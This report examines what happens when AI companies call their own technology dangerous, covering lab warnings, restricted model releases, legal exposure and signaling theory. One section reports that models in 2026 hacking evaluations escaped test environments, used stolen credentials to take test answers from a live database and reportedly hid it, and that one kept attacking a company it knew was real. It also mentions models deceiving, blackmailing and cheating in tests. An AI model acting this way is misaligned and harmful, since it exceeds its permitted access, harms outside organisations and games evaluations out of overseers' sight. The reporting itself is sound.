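# What happens when AI companies publicly call their own technology dangerous

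## What have AI companies said about the dangers of their own technology?

The artificial intelligence (AI) models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from enormous collections of text, code and images, and even their developers find out what a new model can do only by testing it. A small number of companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable models. OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, run by Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI build rival models.

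Leaders and employees of these companies have said publicly that their own technology could cause serious harm. They have warned of lost jobs, cyberattacks and engineered diseases. The most serious warnings are about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. As early as 2014, Musk suggested that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but the warnings grew sharper and far more detailed in 2026.

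### Five kinds of warning

- Statements about extinction. On May 30, 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- Forecasts of job losses. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he repeated the forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026.
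- Models held back as too dangerous. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, when more than 99% of the software flaws that the model had found were still unpatched, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The company gave access only to selected organizations, among them, as Fortune (2026) reported, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI had released an earlier model, GPT-2, in stages in 2019.
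- Disclosures of incidents. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company.
- Legal risk factors. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe, in a prospectus called Form S-1, the dangers that could hurt its business, and it is legally liable for what it writes. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary applications, which were not public at that point, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, a story from the news agency AFP.

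Outsiders can check some of these statements much more easily than others. Nobody can test a claim about extinction in time for the answer to be useful. A job forecast for 2030 is testable, and a similar forecast by Amodei can already be checked. Early in 2025 he said that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found this largely true inside Anthropic, while the share at most other businesses was 20% to 40%. Incident disclosures describe past events, so the victims can contradict them.

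Employees issue warnings too, often when they leave. In February 2026 one researcher left Anthropic, in part to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", and another left OpenAI over ethical concerns. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* described these cases but added that most people at the labs still expected to steer the technology without great damage to society.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

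The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote the 22-word sentence that the lab leaders signed. It calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported it the day it came out. The organizers said they wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about, and to let experts who took those risks seriously see how many others did too.

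The names on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* matter more than its wording. Besides the three chief executives, the signatories include Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer; Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of xAI; and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, also signed, but Meta's executives did not.

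People with quite different views could sign the statement because it gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about. The signatories also didn't promise to change anything at their own companies. The statement is good evidence that the heads of three rival labs were willing to publicly acknowledge the possibility of extinction, but weak evidence of how likely any of them thought it was.

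### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei filled in much of the missing detail in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay he published on his personal blog on January 26, 2026. He defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser would fear if such a country appeared around 2027. He names five dangers. The country might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use it to cause mass destruction, or a dictator or company might use it to seize power. Even a peaceful one could put huge numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change could destabilize societies in unforeseen ways.

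In the essay, Amodei argues against two opposing views about whether AI could develop hostile aims. Some people think a model trained to follow instructions cannot become dangerous unprompted. Amodei replies that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat in tests. Others think catastrophe is close to inevitable, because a model trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them and will then seek it everywhere. He replies that this treats a loose argument about incentives as a proof. He says Anthropic's research has found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text and do not pursue one goal single-mindedly.

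His worry rests on a weaker claim that is harder to dismiss. He argues that training produces strange behavior for many reasons, and that some of this behavior will be persistent and some destructive. In a very capable system that people cannot reliably control, the combination could be dangerous. He calls this a real risk but denies that it is inevitable, "or even probable", from first principles.

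Press coverage dropped some of these hedges. Kahn read the essay as saying that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years, but Amodei wrote of "a decent chance" in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. As Kahn pointed out, Amodei had been describing the same dangers for years, though he now used starker language and sometimes shorter timelines. On policy, Amodei was fairly restrained, asking for limited rules now and stronger ones only if evidence of imminent, concrete danger appeared.

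### What a stated probability means

Amodei gave no probability of catastrophe in the essay, but wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. At an Axios event in Washington in September 2025, he put the chance that things go really badly at 25%. Musk said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%. Hassabis has declined to give a figure, saying only that the risk is not zero.

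These percentages are statements of personal belief. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from the many fires they have counted, but nobody has a count of AI catastrophes. Someone who says 25% thinks disaster is about as likely as two coin tosses both landing heads. That is compatible with "our odds are good", since it leaves a 75% chance that things turn out acceptably.

The numbers are also hard to compare. Musk was talking about the end of humanity, whereas "really badly" could include less severe outcomes. The speakers rarely give a time limit or say whether they assume governments will step in. No public evidence would let an outsider show that 25% is right and 15% is wrong. If the speaker is sincere, a figure like this shows that he doesn't consider the danger negligible, but little more than that.

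### The June 2026 warnings about self-improving AI

In June 2026 both companies discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement. Anthropic published its post on June 4, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* relies largely on internal company figures. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also gives each new model a small AI training program and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times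 faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude was still much worse than people at choosing which problems to work on.

Anthropic then sketched three futures. Progress might stall, which it thought unlikely. AI might do most of the development work while people set the direction, which it thought the evidence pointed to. Or AI might build its successors alone, which it called "plausible" but not inevitable. The danger in that last case is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Today's models rarely misbehave, but if each generation builds the next, small faults could become more frequent and harder to understand. Anthropic also thought the models might solve this problem themselves. It said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the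 same.

OpenAI followed on June 8 with *Built for broad benefit*, in which Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 the company "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working alongside its own researchers. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.) They also wrote that automating everything would be dangerous. AFP reported that OpenAI had gone further than Anthropic and predicted recursive self-improvement by that month. That version has persisted, although the original describes only partial automation with people still involved. OpenAI treated the automated researcher as a goal, partly because it expects to need AI's help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions and values.

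### Models that broke into outside systems

Within weeks, the labs had real incidents to report. In each of the four cases below, a company was testing how well its models could hack, and the models attacked real systems outside the test.

| Company | Date of disclosure (2026) | How the models reached the internet | What they broke into |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | July 21 | They exploited a previously unknown software flaw | Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data |
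| Anthropic | July 30 | A testing partner's setup left access open by mistake | Three organizations |
| Meta | August 5 | The same kind of mistake, at the same partner | One company |
| Google | September 18 | The same partner again; access was open unintentionally | Three companies |

OpenAI's case is the most alarming. OpenAI (2026) reported that it was running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on a hacking test called ExploitGym. It had made the models less likely to refuse such work so that it could measure their full ability. The test environment let them install software packages and nothing more. The models found a flaw in the program that supplied the packages, worked through OpenAI's network to a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials and further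 flaws to take the answers from Hugging Face's live database. ABC News reported in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that about 700 agents (copies of a model acting on their own) were involved and that they had tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI later paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own past test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, had left the machines online, but Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after identifying it as real in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 real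 systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behavior.

The same error at Irregular caused Meta's incident, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

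These events make it harder to tell what the warnings caused. A customer who grew nervous about AI in the spring of 2026 may have been responding to something Amodei said, but by August the cause could have been a break-in. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), technology analyst Patrick Moorhead said that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and made security a higher priority when companies choose a supplier. He also said that they had made chief executives pay closer attention to risks they had heard about for years, so the earlier warnings may have shaped how people took the news. The effects of the warnings and the incidents are even harder to separate because a disclosure can be both a warning and an advertisement. OpenAI's post described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and, a few paragraphs later, encouraged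 security teams to apply for access to its models.

### How the other labs sound

OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents containing data, admissions and policy proposals. Anthropic has usually been gloomier. In June, OpenAI compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, but by September its chief scientist sounded at least as worried as Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

Google DeepMind's leaders signed the 2023 statement, but Google has been much quieter about its own models. Gemini broke into three companies' systems during security tests in May 2026, and Google confirmed the incidents in September. The Wall Street Journal first reported them, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). By then, Google was one of the few labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a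 security testing mishap*. Google said that the models had caused no damage and that it did not see the behavior as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about its own incidents, so the two companies differed mostly in how soon they spoke and how much they disclosed.

Meta said even less. Huo (2026), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, called its statement "very brief and vague", although Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. xAI's warnings come mainly from Musk, in short posts on X without the technical detail that OpenAI and Anthropic supply. Tone is a poor guide to private belief in all these cases. Hassabis signed the same sentence about extinction as Altman and Amodei, but his company did not disclose its incidents for four months.

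### September 2026

- September 6: OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) admitted that the company does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full, aligned recursive self-improvement. On the same day Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind", in which he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported.
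- The week of September 7: Anthropic said that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.
- Shortly before September 12: Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.
- September 12: Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).
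- The same weekend: Altman wrote that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".
- By September 15: Musk had pointed his followers back to his 2014 comparison with nuclear weapons.
- September 18: Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

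## How can calling a product dangerous help or hurt the company that makes it?

The same risk warning can persuade an investor that a lab has built something powerful and persuade a bank's security chief to keep the product off the bank's network. Most research on how such statements work is older than today's labs and concerns other speakers, such as defendants, advertisers and job applicants. It suggests three ways a warning can help a company and three ways it can hurt.

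### Danger as evidence of power

An AI model's danger and its usefulness often come from the same ability, whereas the danger in most products is a defect that gives buyers nothing. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its systems or help a thief break into them, so a lab that describes the threat is also describing the product. Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic published a 244-page system card (the document in which a lab reports its tests of a model) for the model, which it did not intend to release to the public. Readers who took the card as a warning also learned that the model was the most capable Anthropic had built.

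A lab's warning about its own technology matters most to people betting on what the lab will build next, because they cannot see that work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from September 2026, pointed out that the big labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later models months ahead. A warning may be one of the few clues outsiders get about a lab's progress.

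Only some dangers make the company look good, though. A lab gains nothing by announcing that its chatbot gives bad tax advice. If warnings were purely advertising, labs would talk about impressive dangers far more than embarrassing ones.

### Admitting a fault first

Trial lawyers sometimes "steal thunder" by revealing damaging facts about their own client before the other side can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested this tactic on mock jurors. In one study, 257 college students read or heard an assault trial in which the damaging evidence was missing, the prosecutor raised it, or the defense attorney raised it first and the prosecutor then repeated it. In a second study, 148 students heard a negligence case in which either the opposing lawyer or the witness himself brought up the witness's weak point. In both studies,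 the evidence did less damage when the side it hurt raised it first, apparently because jurors found that side more credible. Dolnik, Case and Williams, in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, later found that the tactic works even when lawyers don't play the evidence down.

Breaking its own bad news can help a company too, but only under certain conditions. Fennis and Stroebe (2014), in *Softening the blow*, ran three experiments in which people learned the same bad news either from the company or from a third party. Companies that broke the news themselves came off better, but only if they already had a poor reputation. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that the benefit disappeared once participants noticed that the company was trying to persuade them. This is a serious problem for AI labs because their critics resemble those participants. Axios observed that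 when a lab warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing".

A company that admits a problem may do better if it also explains why it is coming forward or how it found the problem. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, told 201 Canadian students about a politician whose team had accepted a banned donation. Some students learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician. In some versions he also explained why he was coming forward, or how his team had found the problem. In pooled results from this and five similar experiments, the extra explanation made the person who confessed seem more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert. Anthropic's July 2026 incident report gave this kind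 of explanation, describing the search through old test runs that had turned up the break-ins. Google confirmed its own incidents only after a newspaper had reported them, and in nearly all of these experiments people were judged less favorably when someone else revealed the problem first.

All of this research concerns events that have already happened and that somebody else might expose, such as a break-in. It applies poorly to a forecast of human extinction, because no rival or reporter was about to reveal the forecast first.

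### Rules that favor the firms that ask for them

In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations and expected businesses to welcome his help in getting rid of expensive ones, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why with a story about laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong, which gives the laws a public justification. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support the same laws because they shut down the legal competition. Regulators are content too, since a simple ban is easy to administer.

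In the AI version, safety advocates are the Baptists and large labs are the bootleggers. Large labs can gain because safety rules often cost about the same whatever a company's size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mandatory testing costs $20 million a year. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on testing, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. A lab that already runs the tests would pay almost nothing extra. If a lab used its warnings to obtain such rules for this reason, that would be regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

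Yandle's theory explains why some coalitions win, but not what their members believe. A chief executive could be terrified of AI and also profit from a licensing law. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) reports that scholars have applied the theory to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Because the theory fits so many cases, it is weak evidence about any one of them.

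Yandle warned that rules that once protected companies can hamper them when technology changes. AI changes faster than most industries, so a lab that gets its current practices written into law may regret it within a few years.

### What a warning costs

#### Customers

Calling a product dangerous can most obviously hurt a company by discouraging people from buying it. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) found that warnings can have this effect, but that the effect can also reverse. They showed 71 smokers an ad for a new cigarette brand, with or without a health warning, and let them order packs, though nobody received any cigarettes. In a second experiment, 74 women saw an ad for an artificial sweetener and could order some either at once or two weeks later.

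| Product and timing | Average order after an ad with a warning | Average order after an ad without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cigarettes, delivery within a day | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Cigarettes, delivery in three months | 5.16 | 0.87 |
| Sweetener, ordered at once | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| Sweetener, ordered two weeks later | 2.92 | 0.80 |

Steinhart and her co-authors think that a warning draws attention to a harm but also makes the ad look honest, because it gives both sides. In their view, people think less about the harm over time but still see the ad as honest. Another of their experiments, with an ad for hair-loss medicine, supports this. Right after seeing the ad, men trusted it equally with or without a warning, but two weeks later they trusted the version with the warning more.

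Most of the groups had fewer than 20 people, so a few large orders could have moved the averages a lot. A smoker also bears the risk personally, whereas a company that buys AI may have to answer to its own customers for any damage. The exact numbers therefore mean little for the AI market. The useful lesson is that a warning's effect on the day can be the opposite of its effect a few weeks later.

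#### Regulators

A lab that asks for regulation does not get to choose the rules. It may want mandatory testing, but a legislator who believes its warning may conclude that the product should not exist. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on new data centers, neither of which would protect an established lab the way regulation protected Yandle's bootleggers.

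#### Courts

A company that has publicly named a danger will find it hard to plead ignorance later. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, and Altman personally, over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. A section of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) headed "OpenAI and Altman Know ChatGPT's Dangers But Ignore Them" opens with Altman's warnings. It quotes his 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and his later worries about AI that designs pathogens or hacks into computers. It also cites the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI admitted that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Most of the rest of the section concerns the company's pursuit of profit, the allegedly rushed safety testing of a later model, GPT-4o, and the accounts of former employees.

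What a company knew can increase the penalty it faces. Under Florida's consumer protection law, a company can owe up to $10,000 for each willful violation, meaning one where it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI could reply that knowing about a danger is different from knowing that it was treating customers unfairly.

The same complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people about ChatGPT. Altman had warned about extinction and engineered diseases, but the harms that Florida lists include suicides, shootings and teenagers who became dependent on a chatbot. A warning about extinction would not have helped a parent protect a child from those harms. Labs' general warnings may therefore help to prove what they knew without counting as the specific warnings that product makers use to defend themselves.

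These are allegations, and a plaintiff has to prove much more than that the company knew of the danger. Another suit, over the death of Zane Shamblin, also rests partly on the claim that OpenAI gave no adequate warning despite "actual and constructive knowledge" of the danger, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Constructive knowledge is what a company should have known. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that the negligence claims in such cases will depend on whether the chatbot caused the harm. Courts may also decline to apply the strict rules for defective products, since they have usually treated software as a service.

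Staying silent gives a company limited protection, because it can still be liable for dangers it should have known about. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A public warning therefore adds less legal risk than it first appears to. A lab that campaigns for a safety law takes on a further risk, because courts often treat a breach of such a law as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

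### Cheap talk

These gains and losses affect how much a listener should believe. A statement that neither harms nor commits the speaker is cheap talk, but it can still carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender can credibly report only a range, not an exact figure. The closer their interests are, the narrower the range can be.

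Suppose a model's danger lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The public wants its caution to match the danger, but the lab wants the public to be 0.1 more cautious, perhaps because fear makes its technology look impressive. If the public took exact figures at face value, a lab whose model had a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. People would learn to subtract the extra 0.1, the lab would exaggerate further, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

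The lab can still be believed if it uses only two words, "low" and "high". With these numbers, it says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The public responds to each word with a level of caution that matches the average danger the word covers, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A lab whose danger is exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it does not care which word it uses. A lab with less danger prefers "low" and a lab with more prefers "high", so neither has a reason to lie. The public learns something, but "high" covers 70% of all cases. If the lab wanted 0.25 more caution than the facts justified, the public would learn nothing even from these two words.

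Labs and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but their interests differ on other matters, such as money. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the subject, a sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants can reveal everything, and one with directly opposed interests can reveal nothing. When interests partly overlap, as they do here, the theory suggests that Amodei's 25% should not move a listener much more than the words "a serious risk" would.

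Economists also study verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold facts but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places it at the opposite end of a scale from cheap talk. Reports of break-ins are close to verifiable disclosure, while forecasts of extinction are close to cheap talk.

### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studied how employers choose among applicants whose ability they cannot observe. If studying is easier for able people, many of them will find a degree worth the effort, while less able people will not. Employers can then learn something about applicants' ability from a degree, even if the courses taught nothing useful. This makes the degree a costly signal, one that people would avoid sending unless it were true of them, because faking it takes too much effort.

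*Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, explains that an expensive signal is believable only if the net benefit of sending it differs between types of sender. Suppose a warning drives away the same number of customers whether or not the model is dangerous. The warning is then equally expensive for honest and dishonest labs, so the expense does not help anyone tell them apart. Holding back a model is more informative, because a lab with a harmless model would lose revenue for nothing, while a lab with a dangerous one would also avoid damage and lawsuits.

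Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET, applied the idea to AI in 2023 and described four ways to make a signal costly:

- Tying hands: making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs: paying from the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- Installment costs: accepting a continuing expense, such as long-term verification of AI systems.
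- Reducible costs: paying up front for something that may later earn the money back, such as research into models that people can interpret.

The law can make a company's warnings less informative. Injured people sue over products that really are dangerous, so admitting a danger creates legal risk mostly for labs whose warnings were true. In a share prospectus, a company can get into more trouble for leaving out a risk than for listing one too many, which encourages it to list everything.

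### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how much it matters what a lab loses by giving a false warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a lab's new model is dangerous. A lab with a dangerous model issues a warning with probability 0.9. Labs with harmless models sometimes warn too, for publicity, and in the first case they do so with probability 0.6.

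Picture 1,000 such labs. About 300 have dangerous models, and 270 of those warn. The other 700 have harmless models, and 420 of those warn. Of the 690 warnings, 270 are true, so the listener's belief after a warning is

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 = 0.39.

The warning has raised the listener's estimate that the model is dangerous only from 0.30 to 0.39. Now suppose that false warnings harm a lab enough that one with a harmless model warns with probability 0.1. Only 70 of the 700 labs with harmless models then warn, and the listener's estimate after a warning becomes 0.27 ÷ 0.34 = 0.79, though the lab may have used exactly the same words in both cases.

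| | False warnings are cheap (0.6) | False warnings are costly (0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief before any statement | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Belief after a warning | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Belief after silence | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If most labs issue warnings regardless of what they have built, a lab that says nothing probably has little to warn about. This is a problem for a lab that wants to stay quiet about a dangerous model, because its silence falsely reassures people.

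A warning's effect also depends on the listener's starting belief. A skeptic who starts with a 0.05 probability that the model is dangerous ends at 0.07 after a warning in the cheap case and 0.32 in the costly one. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same warning and still disagree a great deal. If labs with harmless models warned as often as labs with dangerous ones, a warning would not change anyone's belief. A lab that describes every new model as frightening risks making its warnings uninformative in the long run.

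### Telling cause from coincidence

It is hard to measure which of these effects is strongest because warnings usually coincide with other news. In the first eight days of June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic announced preliminary applications to sell shares and published posts about AI that improves itself. If a pollster found the public more worried on June 9 than on May 31, any of these events, among others, could explain the increase.

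A warning and its supposed effect also often have a common cause. A lab that trains a much stronger model will tend to issue a sharper warning, win more customers and raise more money, so warnings and funding would rise together even if investors ignored the warnings. A warning that comes just before a funding round doesn't show that it helped raise the money, since the lab could have timed it that way.

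The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 shows how much the effect of a warning depends on circumstances. Posts about his warning drew 142 million views on X, and members of Congress from both parties responded within days. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and Axios noted that Amodei and others had been making similar warnings for years. His words mattered, but they might have gone almost unnoticed a year earlier, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, people grew angry about data centers, and an election drew near.

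Researchers cannot observe what would have happened if the lab had stayed silent, so they can only look for a good substitute. Four kinds of evidence offer one.

An event study estimates how a warning affected a company's share price by comparing the price's move after the news with the move that the wider market would predict. The method works best when the news has a precise time and nothing else that day affects the price. It also needs a traded share, so for a lab that has not yet listed, researchers have to use the shares of its suppliers, backers and competitors instead.

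In a survey experiment, researchers choose at random who reads a warning and who reads something else. Random assignment is the best available protection against coincidence, because any sizable difference between the groups then comes from the warning. But participants often answer hypothetical questions minutes after reading the text, and Steinhart's studies of cigarettes and sweeteners suggest that their answers could reverse within two weeks. Many participants will also have heard similar warnings in the news, so the two groups differ less than the researchers intended.

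*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, notes that concern about AI's risks appears to have grown in the few public polls that asked the same questions more than once. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the statement on extinction in May 2023, so comparing a poll taken before both with one taken after both cannot show how much of the change came from using the technology and how much from hearing its makers worry about it.

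Researchers can also compare labs that warn with labs that do not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one lab's sales grow by 10% in the three months after it issues a warning, while a silent competitor's grow by 25%. The warning may have reduced the first lab's growth by 15 percentage points, even though its sales rose. This estimate assumes that the two labs would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is a strong assumption because there are only a handful of frontier labs and the ones that warn differ from the others in their products and customers. It also assumes that the warning affected only the lab that issued it. If the warning frightened buyers away from AI in general, the competitor lost sales too, and the true reduction was greater than 15 points. If buyers instead moved to the competitor, part of the gap is the competitor's gain, and the true reduction was smaller.

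## What happened when companies held back a model as too dangerous?

A lab that holds back a finished model as too dangerous is making a claim about something that already exists, while most warnings about AI concern the future. Outside testers can sometimes measure the model, and competitors will eventually build one like it, so the public may learn whether the claim was true. In a restricted release, a lab gives a model only to selected users, or releases it in steps, because it considers the model dangerous. The two main cases are OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In the seven years between them, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, no developer delayed a major language model for fear that it would disrupt society.

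### GPT-2 and fake text

GPT-2 was a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for several paragraphs in the same style. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company withheld the full model because people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

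OpenAI's announcement made fairly modest claims about GPT-2. Even on familiar topics, the model produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI expected other researchers to reproduce its work and wanted the delay to give people time to discuss the consequences first. It also admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the post with six others.

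OpenAI then released the model in four sizes over nine months, while other groups caught up.

| Release (2019) | Parameters | Share of the full model | What others had done by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | 8% | |
| May | 355 million | 23% | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model, Grover, and had also withheld its largest versions |
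| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Two students had published their own full-size copy |

The two Brown University students, Gokaslan and Cohen, had not worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training their copy at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They reasoned that publishing it would do more good than harm, because many other people could make a copy too and defenders needed such models to recognize machine-written text. Their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most standard tests. Connor Leahy, another independent researcher, described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he trained a full-size copy in about a week. He conceded in an *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than the original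 despite being nearly identical on paper, so copying GPT-2 was cheap but still took some skill.

These copies show that OpenAI could not have kept this kind of model from the public for long. OpenAI's follow-up reports give more evidence on whether it was dangerous. In August, OpenAI described a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. In November, OpenAI reported that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version that was already public. The company took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

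GPT-2's text was convincing, as OpenAI had claimed, but the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some online discussion of how the model might help with spam and phishing. This evidence was limited because OpenAI reported it on the day it released the full model, so it could only describe what people had done with the smaller ones. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) adds that OpenAI was mostly watching online communities, where it could notice public plans but not a government or criminal group working in private. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

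### Was the worry about GPT-2 misplaced?

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called OpenAI's nervousness about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", although he credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing each new generation of models so that society can adjust gradually. There is good evidence for his view. Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, and by 2024 a model of the same class cost about $20 to train (Willison, 2024). If GPT-2 had been enough to flood the internet with effective disinformation, someone would probably have noticed. But Altman was not a neutral judge. He published the remark 19 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and he has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

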